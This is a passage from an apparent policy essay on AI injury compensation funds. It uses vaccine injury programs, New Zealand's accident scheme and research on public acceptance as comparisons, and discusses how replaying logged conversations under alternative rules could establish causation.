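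The levy itself may once have encouraged safety a little. Until the late 1990s, the tax on each vaccine reflected its expected liability costs. It was $4.56 for a dose of DTP but six cents for the version without the whooping cough component. A tax like this can encourage a switch to a safer type of vaccine if that type is taxed less, but it does not reward a manufacturer for making the same type more carefully than its competitors. The current flat tax gives no incentive to do either.

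### The rotavirus withdrawal

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The first vaccine against it, RotaShield, reached the American market in 1998. A few infants in the trials had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another, but the trials were too small to show whether the vaccine was responsible. Officials recommended watching for the condition, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, and less than a year later vaccination was suspended on the strength of 15 reports to VAERS. The manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew RotaShield in October 1999. Studies put the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

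Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes how Merck tested it before licensing in a trial of about 70,000 infants. Half received the vaccine and half a placebo. Researchers contacted the families one, two and six weeks after each dose, and a safety board could stop the trial early if too many cases appeared in the vaccine group. Simulations suggested that a vaccine as risky as RotaShield would have had an 85% to 91% chance of crossing the stopping limits. The trial found a similar risk in both groups.

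Heyse and most of the other authors worked for Merck, but later research broadly supports their result. *Childhood Intussusception* reports one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants in some countries with Merck's vaccine and a competing one. That is at most a fifth of the risk from RotaShield, and too small for even Merck's trial to detect reliably.

Wyeth withdrew its vaccine and Merck ran a very large safety trial while the law protected both from most lawsuits. Merck knew that regulators and doctors would ask about intussusception, and it would have struggled to sell its own vaccine without an answer. This is only one case, but it shows that licensing and injury reports can do a lot to keep producers careful when lawsuits pose little threat.

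### New Zealand after 1974

New Zealand removed the threat of ordinary injury lawsuits for almost everyone at once. If that threat had been keeping people careful, accidents should have increased.

Road deaths peaked at 843 in 1973, the year before the scheme began, and then fell. In a 1985 study, the legal scholar Craig Brown found no sign that the scheme had made people drive less carefully. But the government had cut the speed limit during the oil crisis in late 1973, which could have hidden a small decline in care. Drivers also had other reasons to be careful, including the risk of being prosecuted or dying in a crash.

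Workplaces give more cause for concern, because New Zealand's rate of fatal accidents at work has long been well above those of Britain and Australia. Injured workers can still sue their employers in Britain and, with restrictions, in much of Australia. But New Zealand also has a lot of dangerous work in farming and forestry, and its safety inspections used to be weak. After an explosion killed 29 men at the Pike River coal mine in 2010, an official inquiry blamed poor regulation as well as the company. Comparing the countries therefore cannot isolate the effect of preventing workers from suing.

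New Zealand has tried to replace some of the lost incentive with experience rating for employers. Thomson Reuters notes that the Woodhouse report rejected the idea and that a new government scrapped an earlier version in 2000. After experience rating returned, the union economist Bill Rosenberg warned that claims could fall without any fall in accidents, the NZ Herald reported.

MBIE's *Impact Summary* (2018) draws on two evaluations of the programme from the mid-2010s, which suggested that employers found it complicated and did not understand it well, and that it had done little to improve their performance. Neither evaluation found that employers were suppressing claims; employers thought the risk of getting caught outweighed the benefit. But the sums at stake were fairly small, and larger ones might tempt more employers to cheat. A separate review of international research linked larger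 incentives to fewer claims, but could not establish whether fewer people had been hurt.

Experience rating also left out most employers. It applied to about 15,000 businesses, 3% of the total, though these employed around 40% of workers. The rest paid their industry's rate, so in the model, a small firm that prevented an accident saved almost nothing on its levy.

ACC wanted stronger incentives, including a higher maximum surcharge and an extra penalty for deaths. MBIE preferred to leave the programme alone until it knew whether the changes would prevent injuries or only discourage claims. MBIE (2021) later thought the incentives might be too weak and careful employers might be subsidising careless ones. According to ACC's *Experience Rating updates*, the maximum surcharge rose from 75% to 100% in April 2022. The higher surcharge is a better test of the theory than the old one, but these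 reviews came too early to assess its effect.

AI developers might respond more strongly than New Zealand's employers did. There are few of them, and a large company can easily hire someone to work out what a levy formula rewards. They might also find it easier to suppress claims, because they hold the records that an injured user needs.

### American drivers and employers

American states with no-fault car insurance generally block lawsuits only for less serious injuries, so they provide evidence on the effects of partial limits. David Cummins, Richard Phillips and Mary Weiss found in 2001 that these states had higher rates of fatal accidents. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia followed states over several decades and concluded in 2004 that no-fault laws had increased traffic deaths. But in 2001 David Loughran of the research organisation RAND found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

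States do not adopt no-fault insurance at random. A state with crowded roads and expensive insurance may be more likely to choose it and may also have an unusual accident rate, so a study's result depends on how it adjusts for such differences. With good studies on both sides, some loss of care seems plausible, but its size is uncertain.

It is also hard to infer how companies would behave from how drivers behave. A careless driver may be hurt in the crash, while an AI developer faces no physical danger from its own product. Companies employ people to think about liability law, which few drivers consider while driving.

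Workers' compensation is probably a better comparison, because the payers are businesses. Although it largely replaces lawsuits, Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi concluded around 1990 that it had reduced workplace deaths in the United States. The model can explain this. Under the old negligence rules, many injured workers received nothing, so their employers bore little of the cost. Workers' compensation pays for many more injuries, without requiring proof that the employer was careless. Because larger employers' premiums also reflect their own injury records, they bear more of the loss than before.

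Moore and Viscusi measured deaths, which employers cannot easily hide, so their result is more convincing than a fall in claims would be. But their conclusion depends on estimating what would have happened without workers' compensation, and states with generous benefits may differ from others in ways that also affect safety.

The two American cases are compatible because limiting lawsuits can make people less careful, while a no-fault scheme that charges companies for the injuries they cause can make them more careful than weak lawsuits did. In *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, Schwartz (1994) reviewed evidence on workers, drivers, doctors and product makers, as well as evidence from New Zealand. He concluded that lawsuits deter some carelessness, but much less than simple economic models predict.

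### What else keeps a product safe?

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that lawsuits may add little to the safety of widely sold products, because regulators and customers already put pressure on manufacturers. If they are right, replacing lawsuits with a fund would do little harm to safety. The argument depends on the strength of that other pressure, which varies a great deal between industries.

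Reputation can change the result in the model. A developer on the flat levy saves only $0.8 million by running the $2 million test. If it would also lose more than $1.2 million in profits by selling an untested assistant, it runs the test. But reputation has this effect only if customers find out which assistant is unsafe, and a man who has a heart attack at home may never learn that a different assistant would have sent him to hospital.

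Lawsuits are one way for customers to find out whether a developer was careless, because they attract publicity and can force a company to hand over internal documents. A fund that replaces lawsuits could therefore weaken a developer's concern for its reputation as well as its fear of paying damages. The effect would be smaller if the fund published what it learned, but a fund that pays quickly without asking who was careless may not learn much.

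Evidence from New Zealand's workplaces suggests that inspection also matters. If a country ends lawsuits and also inspects too little, it may see more accidents, but its accident figures will not show which was responsible.

### How far does the vaccine record apply to AI?

Frontier AI resembles vaccines in several important ways. A few large companies supply enormous numbers of people, so even a tiny risk injures someone. Most users benefit, and many injuries look like ordinary illness. Developers also have reputations to protect. These similarities make a fund attractive and suggest that developers would respond to what it charged them.

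The biggest difference is that the FDA has to approve a vaccine before a company can market it, and can demand more evidence first. Some medical software also needs FDA clearance, but American developers do not generally need approval to release a general-purpose chatbot, even one that answers medical questions. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, but it is not law. Without an approval process, there may be no regulator to set a minimum level of care when people can no longer sue.

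Such a process could work quite well for the chest-pain assistant. A regulator could run the assistant on hundreds of thousands of old medical records in which the outcome is already known, which is impossible with a vaccine. That would be a good way to discover, for example, that the assistant underestimated women's risk. A trial as large as Merck's would be of limited use, because 70,000 conversations would produce only about two rule harms and probably at most one defect harm.

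There also appears to be no independent national system for tracking injuries linked to chatbots. For vaccines, the government runs VAERS, and outside researchers can examine its data, although Philipson and colleagues found that manufacturers supplied 42% of the reports, compared with 30% from health care providers. A doctor who treats a heart attack has little reason to ask whether the patient consulted an AI, and the developer keeps the log of what the AI told the patient.

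Even with a good reporting system, AI injuries would be harder to spot than vaccine injuries. Fifteen cases of intussusception stood out because the illness is rare in young infants and usually appeared within days of vaccination. Heart attacks are not rare among people with chest pain, so the assistant's ten harms caused by defects per million conversations would be hidden among 200 heart attacks that it missed while following the threshold correctly.

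AI products also change much faster than vaccines. A vaccine can stay the same for decades, so evidence about its side effects remains useful. A developer may replace its model several times a year, but New Zealand's experience rating is based on three years of claims. By the time a bad record raised the levy, the developer might have withdrawn the model that caused the injuries, and its replacement could have different faults.

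The vaccine record only weakly supports ending lawsuits over AI. Vaccine companies kept working on better products under a flat tax, but they could not sell one until the FDA approved it, and the government used a database to watch for problems afterwards. An AI developer could pay a similar tax without facing either check.

The risk that a fund will make developers less careful is much greater for some injuries than for others. Lawsuits give the chest-pain developer little reason to prevent the 30 rule harms, because it would probably win those cases. Paying these people from a fund should therefore reduce safety little, if at all, whoever finances it. The ten people with defect harms have much stronger claims, and the prospect of paying them is one of the developer's main reasons to look for software errors and to test the assistant on women's symptoms. If the fund also took over those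 claims and charged all five developers the same, each would save only a fifth of the cost of the injuries it prevented.

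## Does paying the injured make a contested rule more acceptable?

The case for paying the 30 people with rule harms depends partly on whether refusing to pay would lead more than 6,400 users (on the invented figures) to go to hospital against the assistant's advice. Supporters of compensation tend to assume that people would react strongly to a refusal and that paying would prevent this.

People often conflate three claims about payment: that it makes a rule fairer, that it makes people accept the rule, and that it makes them trust whoever set it. A woman could believe that the fund should pay her injured neighbour, yet ignore the assistant's advice when her own chest hurts and suspect the panel of trading lives for hospital budgets. The claim about fairness is moral and doesn't depend on whether payment changes anyone's mind. Researchers can test the claims about acceptance and trust, though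 most of the tests so far concern vaccines and nuclear waste.

### Vaccine funds and willingness to vaccinate

Very few studies have examined whether an injury fund makes people more willing to be vaccinated. In a day-and-a-half search for *COVID-19 Rapid Evidence Profile #22*, Bhuiya, Waddell and colleagues (2020) found four, all American. A 2006 paper linked the vaccine injury program to high vaccination rates, but American schools also require vaccines, so the rates might have been high anyway. In 1996, government advisers considered adding two adult vaccines to the program, and their staff found no evidence that this would lead more adults to get vaccinated. A survey of 1,236 doctors who treated children found that knowing about the program did not affect how likely they were to encourage argumentative parents to vaccinate.

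A compensation fund cannot reassure people who have never heard of it. *Vaccine injury redress programmes* (Keane, Moloney and colleagues, 2019) describes years of criticism of HRSA for failing to publicise the American program. Researchers who observed vaccinations at two public clinics in Kansas and Louisiana never heard staff mention the program.

The most encouraging result comes from England, where childhood vaccination is voluntary. In *Parental preferences for a mandatory vaccination scheme in England*, Smith and Carter (2022) asked 1,001 parents of young children to imagine that vaccination was compulsory. Each parent compared 16 pairs of schemes that differed in their incentives, penalties, exemptions and other features. About 66% preferred schemes that offered compensation for very rare, severe side effects. Compensation influenced their decisions less than cash incentives or penalties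 did, but more than the choice of vaccine or the right to opt out.

These parents were judging a rule, which makes the study more relevant to AI than a count of vaccinations would be. But they had to choose between two versions of the rule each time, even if they opposed both. Compensation might therefore make a compulsory scheme less unpopular without winning over its opponents or getting more children vaccinated.

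The American smallpox vaccination campaign of 2003 is a real case, but it is hard to interpret. The government wanted to vaccinate about half a million health workers in case of a terrorist attack, and began without a dedicated compensation fund. In February, CDC director Julie Gerberding acknowledged that worries about compensation might explain why so few workers were volunteering, according to *Vaccination plan still meeting resistance*. A compensation plan followed in April, but by then reports of heart inflammation and fatal heart problems had brought safety fears to a peak, according to a timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005).

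The campaign was nearly over within six months, with about 40,000 people vaccinated, according to Relias Media's *IOM*. The Institute of Medicine's panel criticised officials for never fully explaining why the vaccine was needed. The lack of a fund may well have put people off. Creating one did not rescue the campaign, but it came too late to be a fair test of whether compensation would have helped.

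### Does a fund make people more afraid?

Health officials have the opposite worry, that publicising a fund will draw attention to injuries. Keane and colleagues report that HRSA tries to balance publicity for the program against messages that encourage vaccination. In a 2019 Atlantic article, summarised by the health care research firm Advisory Board, James Hamblin argued that rising payouts may make vaccines seem more dangerous than they are. Few people who see the totals will know that most awards are settlements. CBS News' *Inside the high-stakes battle over vaccine injury compensation, autism and public trust* (2025) warns that treating payments as proof of harm could undermine confidence in vaccines.

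The program's physician leaders conceded that its existence might support some of the critics' arguments, but they thought it encouraged wide acceptance of vaccination by treating people humanely. Peter Todd, a British vaccine injury lawyer whose clients would benefit from generous compensation, predicts in the International Bar Association's *Pandemics and profits* that it would reduce hesitancy. These are all opinions, and Smith and Carter's experiment cannot settle the matter because they mentioned severe side effects to every parent, whether or not the scheme offered compensation.

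Experiments on paying people to get vaccinated come closer to testing this, since critics feared that the payments would also arouse suspicion. Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023), in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, followed up a Swedish trial that had offered 1,131 people about $24 for a first COVID-19 vaccination and 3,888 others nothing. The offer had raised the vaccination rate by four percentage points. Months later, the two groups had almost the same trust in vaccine providers and the same beliefs about vaccine safety, and the study was large enough to rule out even a small negative effect. In a second experiment, telling Americans about their state's payments had no negative effects either.

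The evidence is mixed. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* reports that incentives reduced intrinsic motivation in a 2021 experiment in Los Angeles County among unvaccinated adults who were unsure about COVID-19 vaccination or did not intend to get it. The evidence from Sweden is stronger because the researchers made real offers and checked official records of later doses. But a fund for injured people brings injury to mind in a way that a $24 payment for vaccination doesn't.

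A notice about a chest-pain fund would have to mention that some people told to stay at home have heart attacks, one in 4,400 of them under the 0.2% threshold. If the notice leads a user to weigh that risk and go to hospital, he has made a better-informed choice, and hiding the fund to prevent this would be hard to defend. The notice does harm only if it makes him greatly overestimate the risk.

The earlier calculation counted only the people put off by a refusal to pay. It should also count users frightened by the fund itself, because each person it scares into an extra visit costs just as much. Refusing therefore costs more than paying only if it sends at least 6,400 more people to hospital than the fund would. The vaccine research gives no reliable estimate of how many people either policy would send.

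### The Swiss nuclear waste survey

The best-known evidence that money can reduce support comes from Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village considered as a nuclear waste site. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents whether they would accept the facility, and 50.8% said yes. They then asked the same people to suppose that parliament had also decided to pay every resident between $2,175 and $6,525 a year, depending on the version of the question. Support fell to 24.6%. When the interviewers raised the offer for those who had refused, only one person changed their mind.

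Frey and Oberholzer-Gee thought the money had displaced a sense of civic duty. Switzerland had to put its waste somewhere, and many residents were willing to do their part until the offer made it a transaction. When interviewers asked residents whether they took the large sums as a sign of danger, which would be another explanation, few said they did.

The design has weaknesses. The same people answered both questions within minutes, so some may have changed their answer because the interviewer seemed to expect it, or held out for more money. The offer was hypothetical, and the survey covered one village.

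A large German experiment later avoided the problem of asking people twice by randomly assigning different offers and asking each person for a single yes or no (*Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?*, 2017). Payments to the community made no difference, while payments to individuals reduced support for new power lines. The paper suggests that the personal payments may have displaced other motivations, signaled danger, or both. The result supports the Swiss finding that personal payments can reduce support, but it does not show that they would halve it elsewhere.

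People who dislike such an offer may still think payment is fair. In a 2023 Swiss poll, gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, 71% agreed with rewarding the region that hosts the country's nuclear waste, as long as the reward was not excessive.

The Swiss offer would have paid Wolfenschiessen's residents for saying yes, whether or not the waste ever hurt anyone. The chest-pain fund would pay people only for injuries, not for supporting the 0.2% threshold. The Swiss result is therefore a good reason not to offer users money to accept a threshold, but only a weak reason to expect a backlash against compensating people who are injured.

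### How people take losing

Researchers who study procedural fairness ask whether people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they think it was made fairly. In a 1990 study of 1,575 Chicago residents, the psychologist Tom Tyler found that their willingness to obey the law depended more on whether they thought the police and courts treated people fairly than on whether they had won or lost. Surveys about the Swiss waste sites had similar results. Oberholzer-Gee, Frey and colleagues (*Panik, Protest und Paralyse*, 1995) found that fair procedure mattered most to people who might live near a site. They disliked procedures that involved auctions, but a large majority approved of giving authority to the affected community.

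Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the losing side's willingness to treat a decision as legitimate. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues tested a way to strengthen it in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026). They recruited 181 Americans online and asked them to vote on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for hiring domestic workers. Every simulated decision went against the participant.

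Some participants had first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Some saw a chart of other people's predicted positions and could listen to recordings of those people describing their experiences. This made four groups: interview and chart, interview only, chart only, and neither.

The chart made losing easier to accept. Among people who had not been interviewed, it raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant above about three quarters of those who had not seen it. Those who saw it also reported understanding better how the decision was reached. Their willingness to comply rose by about half as much as their trust, but this result could more easily be due to chance. Their opinions on the proposals hardly changed, so they seem to have accepted the decisions without coming to agree with them.

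The interview made people feel more heard but did not clearly increase their trust. The chart also raised trust much less among those who had been interviewed, by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants had invested more in the process and so felt more resentment when they lost. The comparison between people with and without interviews is less reliable than the one for the chart, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately. If the explanation is right, though, asking people for their views on an AI rule and then deciding against those views could cause resentment.

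The losers in the experiment, like a panel member who preferred the 0.1% threshold, did not get the outcome they preferred, but none of them lost wages or was passed over for a job. The man with permanent heart damage has lost far more, and an explanation that satisfies the panel member may not satisfy him. The experiment also offered no compensation, so it cannot show whether payment would have increased acceptance further.

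There is also evidence that procedures matter less than Tyler's work suggests. In 2019 the Swedish political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues reported many experiments in which fair procedures helped, but whether people got the outcome they wanted mattered far more. That leaves more room for compensation, which improves the outcome for the injured person but does nothing for someone who objects to the threshold and is never hurt.

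### Trust depends on how the fund behaves

If a fund treats claimants badly, people may lose trust in those who created it. Keane and colleagues describe a small survey of people who had filed claims with the American vaccine program. About half thought their award was inadequate to cover their medical care, and 30% thought it was adequate. People who received money were more satisfied with the process, but 43% of respondents were dissatisfied with how the program calculated damages, and 32% were satisfied. Keane and colleagues use these answers as a rough guide to public acceptance, though claimants may see the program very differently from people who have never needed it.

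Changing the compensation rules can create lasting opponents. Many parents were furious when the health department narrowed the Vaccine Injury Table in 1995. Barbara Loe Fisher, who led a parents' group that became the National Vaccine Information Center, was an outspoken critic of the changes. Even so, the political scientists Jeb Barnes and Thomas Burke concluded that the compensation program had on balance reduced conflict over vaccines.

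Acceptance may also depend on who pays. In *Canadian national surveys on pandemic influenza preparations*, conducted around the 2009 swine flu pandemic, 77% of respondents supported compensation from manufacturers for people injured by a vaccine, and 60% supported compensation from the government (they could favour both). Nearly three quarters said their trust in the authorities would fall a great deal if wealthier people received special privileges. An AI fund that paid more to claimants who could afford lawyers and medical experts might also reduce trust.

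Opinion polls on AI need careful wording to be useful here. If asked who should pay for "harm caused by AI", people will probably imagine a reckless company and say the company should. They might answer differently if the question described a careful developer, a threshold the law required it to use, and taxpayers who saved money as a result.

### What injured people want besides money

Money is only part of what many injured people want. Marie Bismark, a New Zealand doctor and lawyer, and her colleagues studied patients injured in public hospitals in 1998. These patients could claim compensation from ACC, complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, or do both. The researchers could classify what people wanted in 154 of the complaints:

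| What the complainant wanted | Share of complaints |
|---|---|
| A change to the system to protect other patients | 45% |
| An explanation | 34% |
| Compensation | 18% |
| Punishment or discipline | 12% |
| An apology or an acceptance of responsibility | 10% |

Many people wanted more than one of these. The figures probably understate how much money mattered, because the Commissioner does not award compensation and people who wanted it had good reason to go to ACC. More than twice as many injured patients filed claims with ACC as complained to the Commissioner. Those with a permanent disability or in their prime working years were especially likely to claim. When a patient had died, the family was much more likely to complain, partly because ACC paid little beyond funeral costs unless the patient had dependants.

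These results do not show that apologies can replace payment. A man who can no longer work needs an income, however good the explanation. But a fund that offers only money would leave many people without what they most wanted, and some would never apply. Scoop's *Kiwis reluctant to claim compensation* reports another study by Bismark, which found that only a small proportion of eligible patients received compensation from ACC. She suggested that some might not know they could claim and others might prefer an apology.

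A fund that bars lawsuits also takes away the injured person's power to demand internal documents and question employees under oath. The woman whose heart attack risk was underestimated might receive $500,000 and never learn that the developer had failed to test the assistant on women's symptoms. Most lawsuits settle before trial, often on confidential terms, but suing would at least give her a chance to seek that information.

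New Zealand deals with this through a separate complaints system. Parliament created the office of the Health and Disability Commissioner in 1994, after an inquiry into an Auckland hospital where doctors had withheld standard treatment, without consent, from women with early signs of cervical cancer. Anyone can complain for free and without a lawyer. The Commissioner can arrange for an advocate to help the patient, organise mediation or investigate, and can refer serious cases for possible disciplinary proceedings. The office also publishes findings so that other hospitals can learn from them.

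People who complain may not get the outcome they want. In Australia, where similar commissions handle complaints, Bismark and colleagues later found that fewer than one in ten people who wanted someone punished saw that happen. New Zealand's Commissioner handles complaints about health and disability services, so a complaint about a nurse's telephone advice would fit the system better than one about a consumer app. An AI fund would need its own commissioner, with the power to obtain the developer's test results and the panel's reasons for choosing the threshold, whether or not the claimant had been paid.

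### Does compensation buy consent?

Critics often describe payments to communities that host dangerous facilities as bribes. People who need money are more likely to accept them, so the poorest may end up bearing the risk. The usual reply is that the facility has to go somewhere, and refusing to pay its neighbours only leaves them worse off.

Compensation could not buy the consent of the 30 people with rule harms, because nobody knows who they are until they are hurt. But a fund could make everyone else more willing to accept the higher threshold. Panel members might worry less about lasting injuries if they knew each person who suffered one would receive $500,000. That is reasonable if they think the higher threshold is fair only when the public pays for the damage. It is more troubling if the promise of money stops them from asking whether the injuries are worth accepting at all.

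The reply to the critics is convincing once the threshold is in force, because withholding the money would not undo any injuries. It is weaker before the panel has decided, because the fund may influence the vote. If members would have chosen 0.1% without a fund, the fund has helped cause the 30 injuries, although it has also spared other people the risks of unnecessary hospital procedures. A panel could test for this influence by voting before and after it learned about the fund and asking members who switched to explain why.

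The objection that compensation buys consent is strongest when claimants must give up the right to sue. Someone who cannot work and has bills to pay may accept a small award because she cannot wait years for a larger one. If a defect caused her injury, the fund could be buying her claim for less than it is worth, and perhaps helping the developer keep the defect secret.

### What vaccines cannot show about AI

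Vaccination usually protects other people as well as the person vaccinated, so the public has a reason to feel indebted to anyone injured by a vaccine. This may partly explain why compensation appeals to parents. A man who follows an AI assistant's advice to stay home with chest pain saves the hospital a visit, but few people would feel as indebted to him.

Vaccination rates are also a poor guide to whether people would follow an AI rule. Schools can require vaccines, and health services can count who has had them, but a user who ignores the assistant's advice to stay at home and goes to hospital may leave no record of that advice. He may also judge the harm differently, since a vaccine injures someone who was healthy, while the assistant fails to get help for someone already ill.

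People could react better or worse to an AI fund than the vaccine record suggests. AI has no equivalent of the decades-old anti-vaccine movement, which treats payments as evidence of a cover-up. But parents usually hear about vaccines from a doctor they know, and people may be less forgiving of a technology company.

None of the vaccine studies varied how the rule was chosen, so they cannot show whether compensation works better when the public has had a real say. Researchers could test this by describing the chest-pain assistant to several thousand people and randomly varying whether a company or a public panel had picked the threshold, and whether a fund would pay the injured. They could then ask participants separately whether the arrangement was fair, whether they trusted the people who chose the threshold, and whether they would stay at home if the assistant told them to.

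## How could a claimant show that the rule caused the injury?

A cyclist hit by a self-driving car can show where and when it hit her. The man with the 0.15% estimate has a harder task, because the assistant did not cause his heart attack but advised him to stay at home. He has to show that he would have escaped lasting damage if the assistant had used a different threshold.

Some victims never used the system. In February 2026 an 18-year-old ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small Canadian town. OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier without alerting the police, and she had opened another, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Survivors are suing the company for negligence. A rule requiring OpenAI to report such accounts might have prevented the killings, but nobody knows what the police would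 have done with the report. Such a rule involves a value trade-off, because a lower bar for reporting would expose more innocent people's conversations. OpenAI set its own policy, but victims of a publicly chosen policy would have the same difficulty proving that it caused their injuries.

### Running the case again

AI allows a test that vaccines do not. A doctor cannot go back and withhold a vaccine from a child who reacted badly, but a developer can give the same conversation to the same model under a different rule:

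1. Keep the conversation, the model version, its settings and the version of the rule in force.
2. Run the conversation again under the chosen rule, to check that the original answer comes back.
3. Replace the chosen rule with the rejected one, change nothing else, and run it again.
4. If the answer changes, treat the injury as a candidate rule harm.

The chest-pain assistant applies the threshold only after estimating the risk, so the logged estimate is enough to work out what advice the lower threshold would have produced.

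This test alone would misclassify the woman whose estimate was too low because of careless testing. A lower threshold would have sent her to hospital, but so would a competent estimate under the chosen threshold. As a second check, the fund therefore needs to determine what a carefully built system would have advised under the chosen rule. The assistant told all four people in this table to stay at home.

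| User | Same system, 0.1% threshold | Sound system, 0.2% threshold | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with a sound estimate of 0.15% | Hospital | Home | Rule harm |
| Man with a sound estimate of 0.08% | Home | Home | Residual harm |
| Man with an estimate of 0.6%, whose warning a software error dropped | Home | Hospital | Defect harm |
| Woman with an estimate of 0.15% that should have been 0.5% | Hospital | Hospital | Defect harm |

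The second check should use what a careful developer could have built at the time, rather than a model released two years later that might have caught almost everyone.

A man who passes both checks has shown only that the advice would have been different. He would still need medical evidence that prompt care would have helped, and the fund would have to assume or decide that he would have followed the advice. If there is a 90% chance that he would have gone to hospital and a 70% chance that treatment would then have saved his heart muscle, there is a 63% chance that the different advice would have saved it.

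### What researchers have tried

Engineers have developed replay mainly to find out why AI agents fail. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that changes either one step of an agent's work, or its instructions, or the model itself, then reruns the remaining steps many times and compares the outcomes. The software found the right step in artificial cases where Shah had planted the cause, but Shah did not validate it on real failures. In a case where two steps both had to go wrong, it gave them nearly equal shares of the blame (0.44 and 0.45).

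*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) comes closer to what a fund would need. Its system treats an omission, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt, as a possible cause. It also separates four questions that lawyers ask about negligence: whether there was a duty, whether someone breached it, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm followed. Du and Chen prove that, under certain assumptions, the system will never classify a rule-following agent as culpable, although it can still classify the agent as causally involved. Rule harms involve causation without breach, and a no-fault fund would pay for them.

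Replay can also miss a cause when two rules have the same effect. Suppose the assistant also had a rule against sending people to hospital if they had had a normal heart scan that month. If the man had had such a scan, lowering the threshold alone would not have changed his advice, and neither would removing the scan rule alone. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating AI incidents, notes that in such cases the usual test gives each cause a score near zero. Du and Chen would give each a responsibility score of one half. A fund should test rules together as well as separately.

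### Random answers and long conversations

A language model may give different answers to the same question. Shah points out that the answers of models hosted by a developer vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because the calculations depend on how many other requests the computer is handling. A changed answer may therefore be due to chance. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites an experiment in which rerunning failed tasks without guidance fixed 6.9% of them.

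A claimant could run the assistant many times under both the chosen rule and the rejected one. Suppose the assistant told a user to stay at home, and it gives that advice in 95 of 100 runs under the chosen rule and 20 of 100 under the rejected one. The probability that the rule made the difference is then at least (95 − 20) / 95, or 79%. A fund would have to decide how large a difference is enough. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of AI behaviour, uses a shift of 30 percentage points as its threshold, but for research rather than compensation.

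Investigators also need to check that a replay matches the original event, because agreement between replays is poor evidence that any of them is faithful. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored saved copies of 24 situations from a software test in which tools failed at random. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 situations when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 when 20% failed. The saved files had left out the position in the random number sequence, and once the researchers restored it, every copy matched the original run. The experiment used no language model, and the differences never changed the final result.

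Many AI rules are harder to swap than a threshold because developers train the model to follow them. In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own, so researchers could have run any conversation through both. A public body could require a developer to train a second model for this purpose, though this would be expensive for a large model. Giving the existing model the rejected rule as a written instruction is cheaper, but may not have the same effect as training.

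Long conversations are the most serious problem for proving causation. The closest real case of alleged harm from a rule is *Raine v. OpenAI*, although OpenAI chose the rule itself. TIME reports that OpenAI's guidelines in 2022 had ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm. Before Adam Raine's death, the company changed them to say that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" but must not encourage self-harm. Under the old rule, ChatGPT might have refused his first message about self-harm. If it had, he would not have received the replies that his later messages responded to. Rerunning the conversation under the old rule could therefore identify the first answer that would have changed, but not what he would have done next.

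Both sides can also use the same log as evidence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI cites Raine's full chat history to argue that ChatGPT did not cause his death. OpenAI says he described having suicidal thoughts years before he used the chatbot, and that it directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A simulated user could continue the conversation under the old rule, but the result would be weak evidence about Raine himself.

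### Who keeps the records?

By the time someone connects an injury with a conversation, the record may have been deleted. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, reported that Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. They recommend keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or more severe, which surely includes advice on chest pain. They also recommend that developers record the exact model version and settings, and give investigators secure access to the model. A fund would also have to require developers to keep a working copy of each retired model for as long as people can claim.

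Users can sometimes supply the conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied 19 people who had shared their logs after psychological harm. But a user's copy would not normally include the risk estimate or show which version of the rule applied, and the victims at Tumbler Ridge had no copy.

Developers often resist handing over evidence they hold. Adams's estate is suing OpenAI because her son killed her after months of talking to ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) calls the suit the first against an AI company over harm to a third party. Fox News reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI declined to give the estate the full chat history. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe a "Catch-22" in which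 claimants cannot get evidence without first showing why they need it, and cannot show that without the evidence. They found 24 disputes over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA for criminal trials, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21.

Cen and colleagues also suggest swapping one kind of access for another. For example, the chest-pain developer could keep its model secret but let the fund's experts run the replay on the developer's computers. If the developer has lost the log or never made one, Yao argues that courts can assume the missing evidence would have counted against the developer, or make the developer prove its case. A fund could pay the claimant and charge the developer.

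If a fund charged rule harms to the public and defect harms to the developer, the developer would have another reason to mislead it. Changing a logged estimate from 0.6% to 0.15% would move a $500,000 bill to taxpayers. Du and Chen's system signs and seals each entry so that later changes are detectable, but it cannot verify that an entry was true when the developer signed it. Independent tests of the model would still be necessary.

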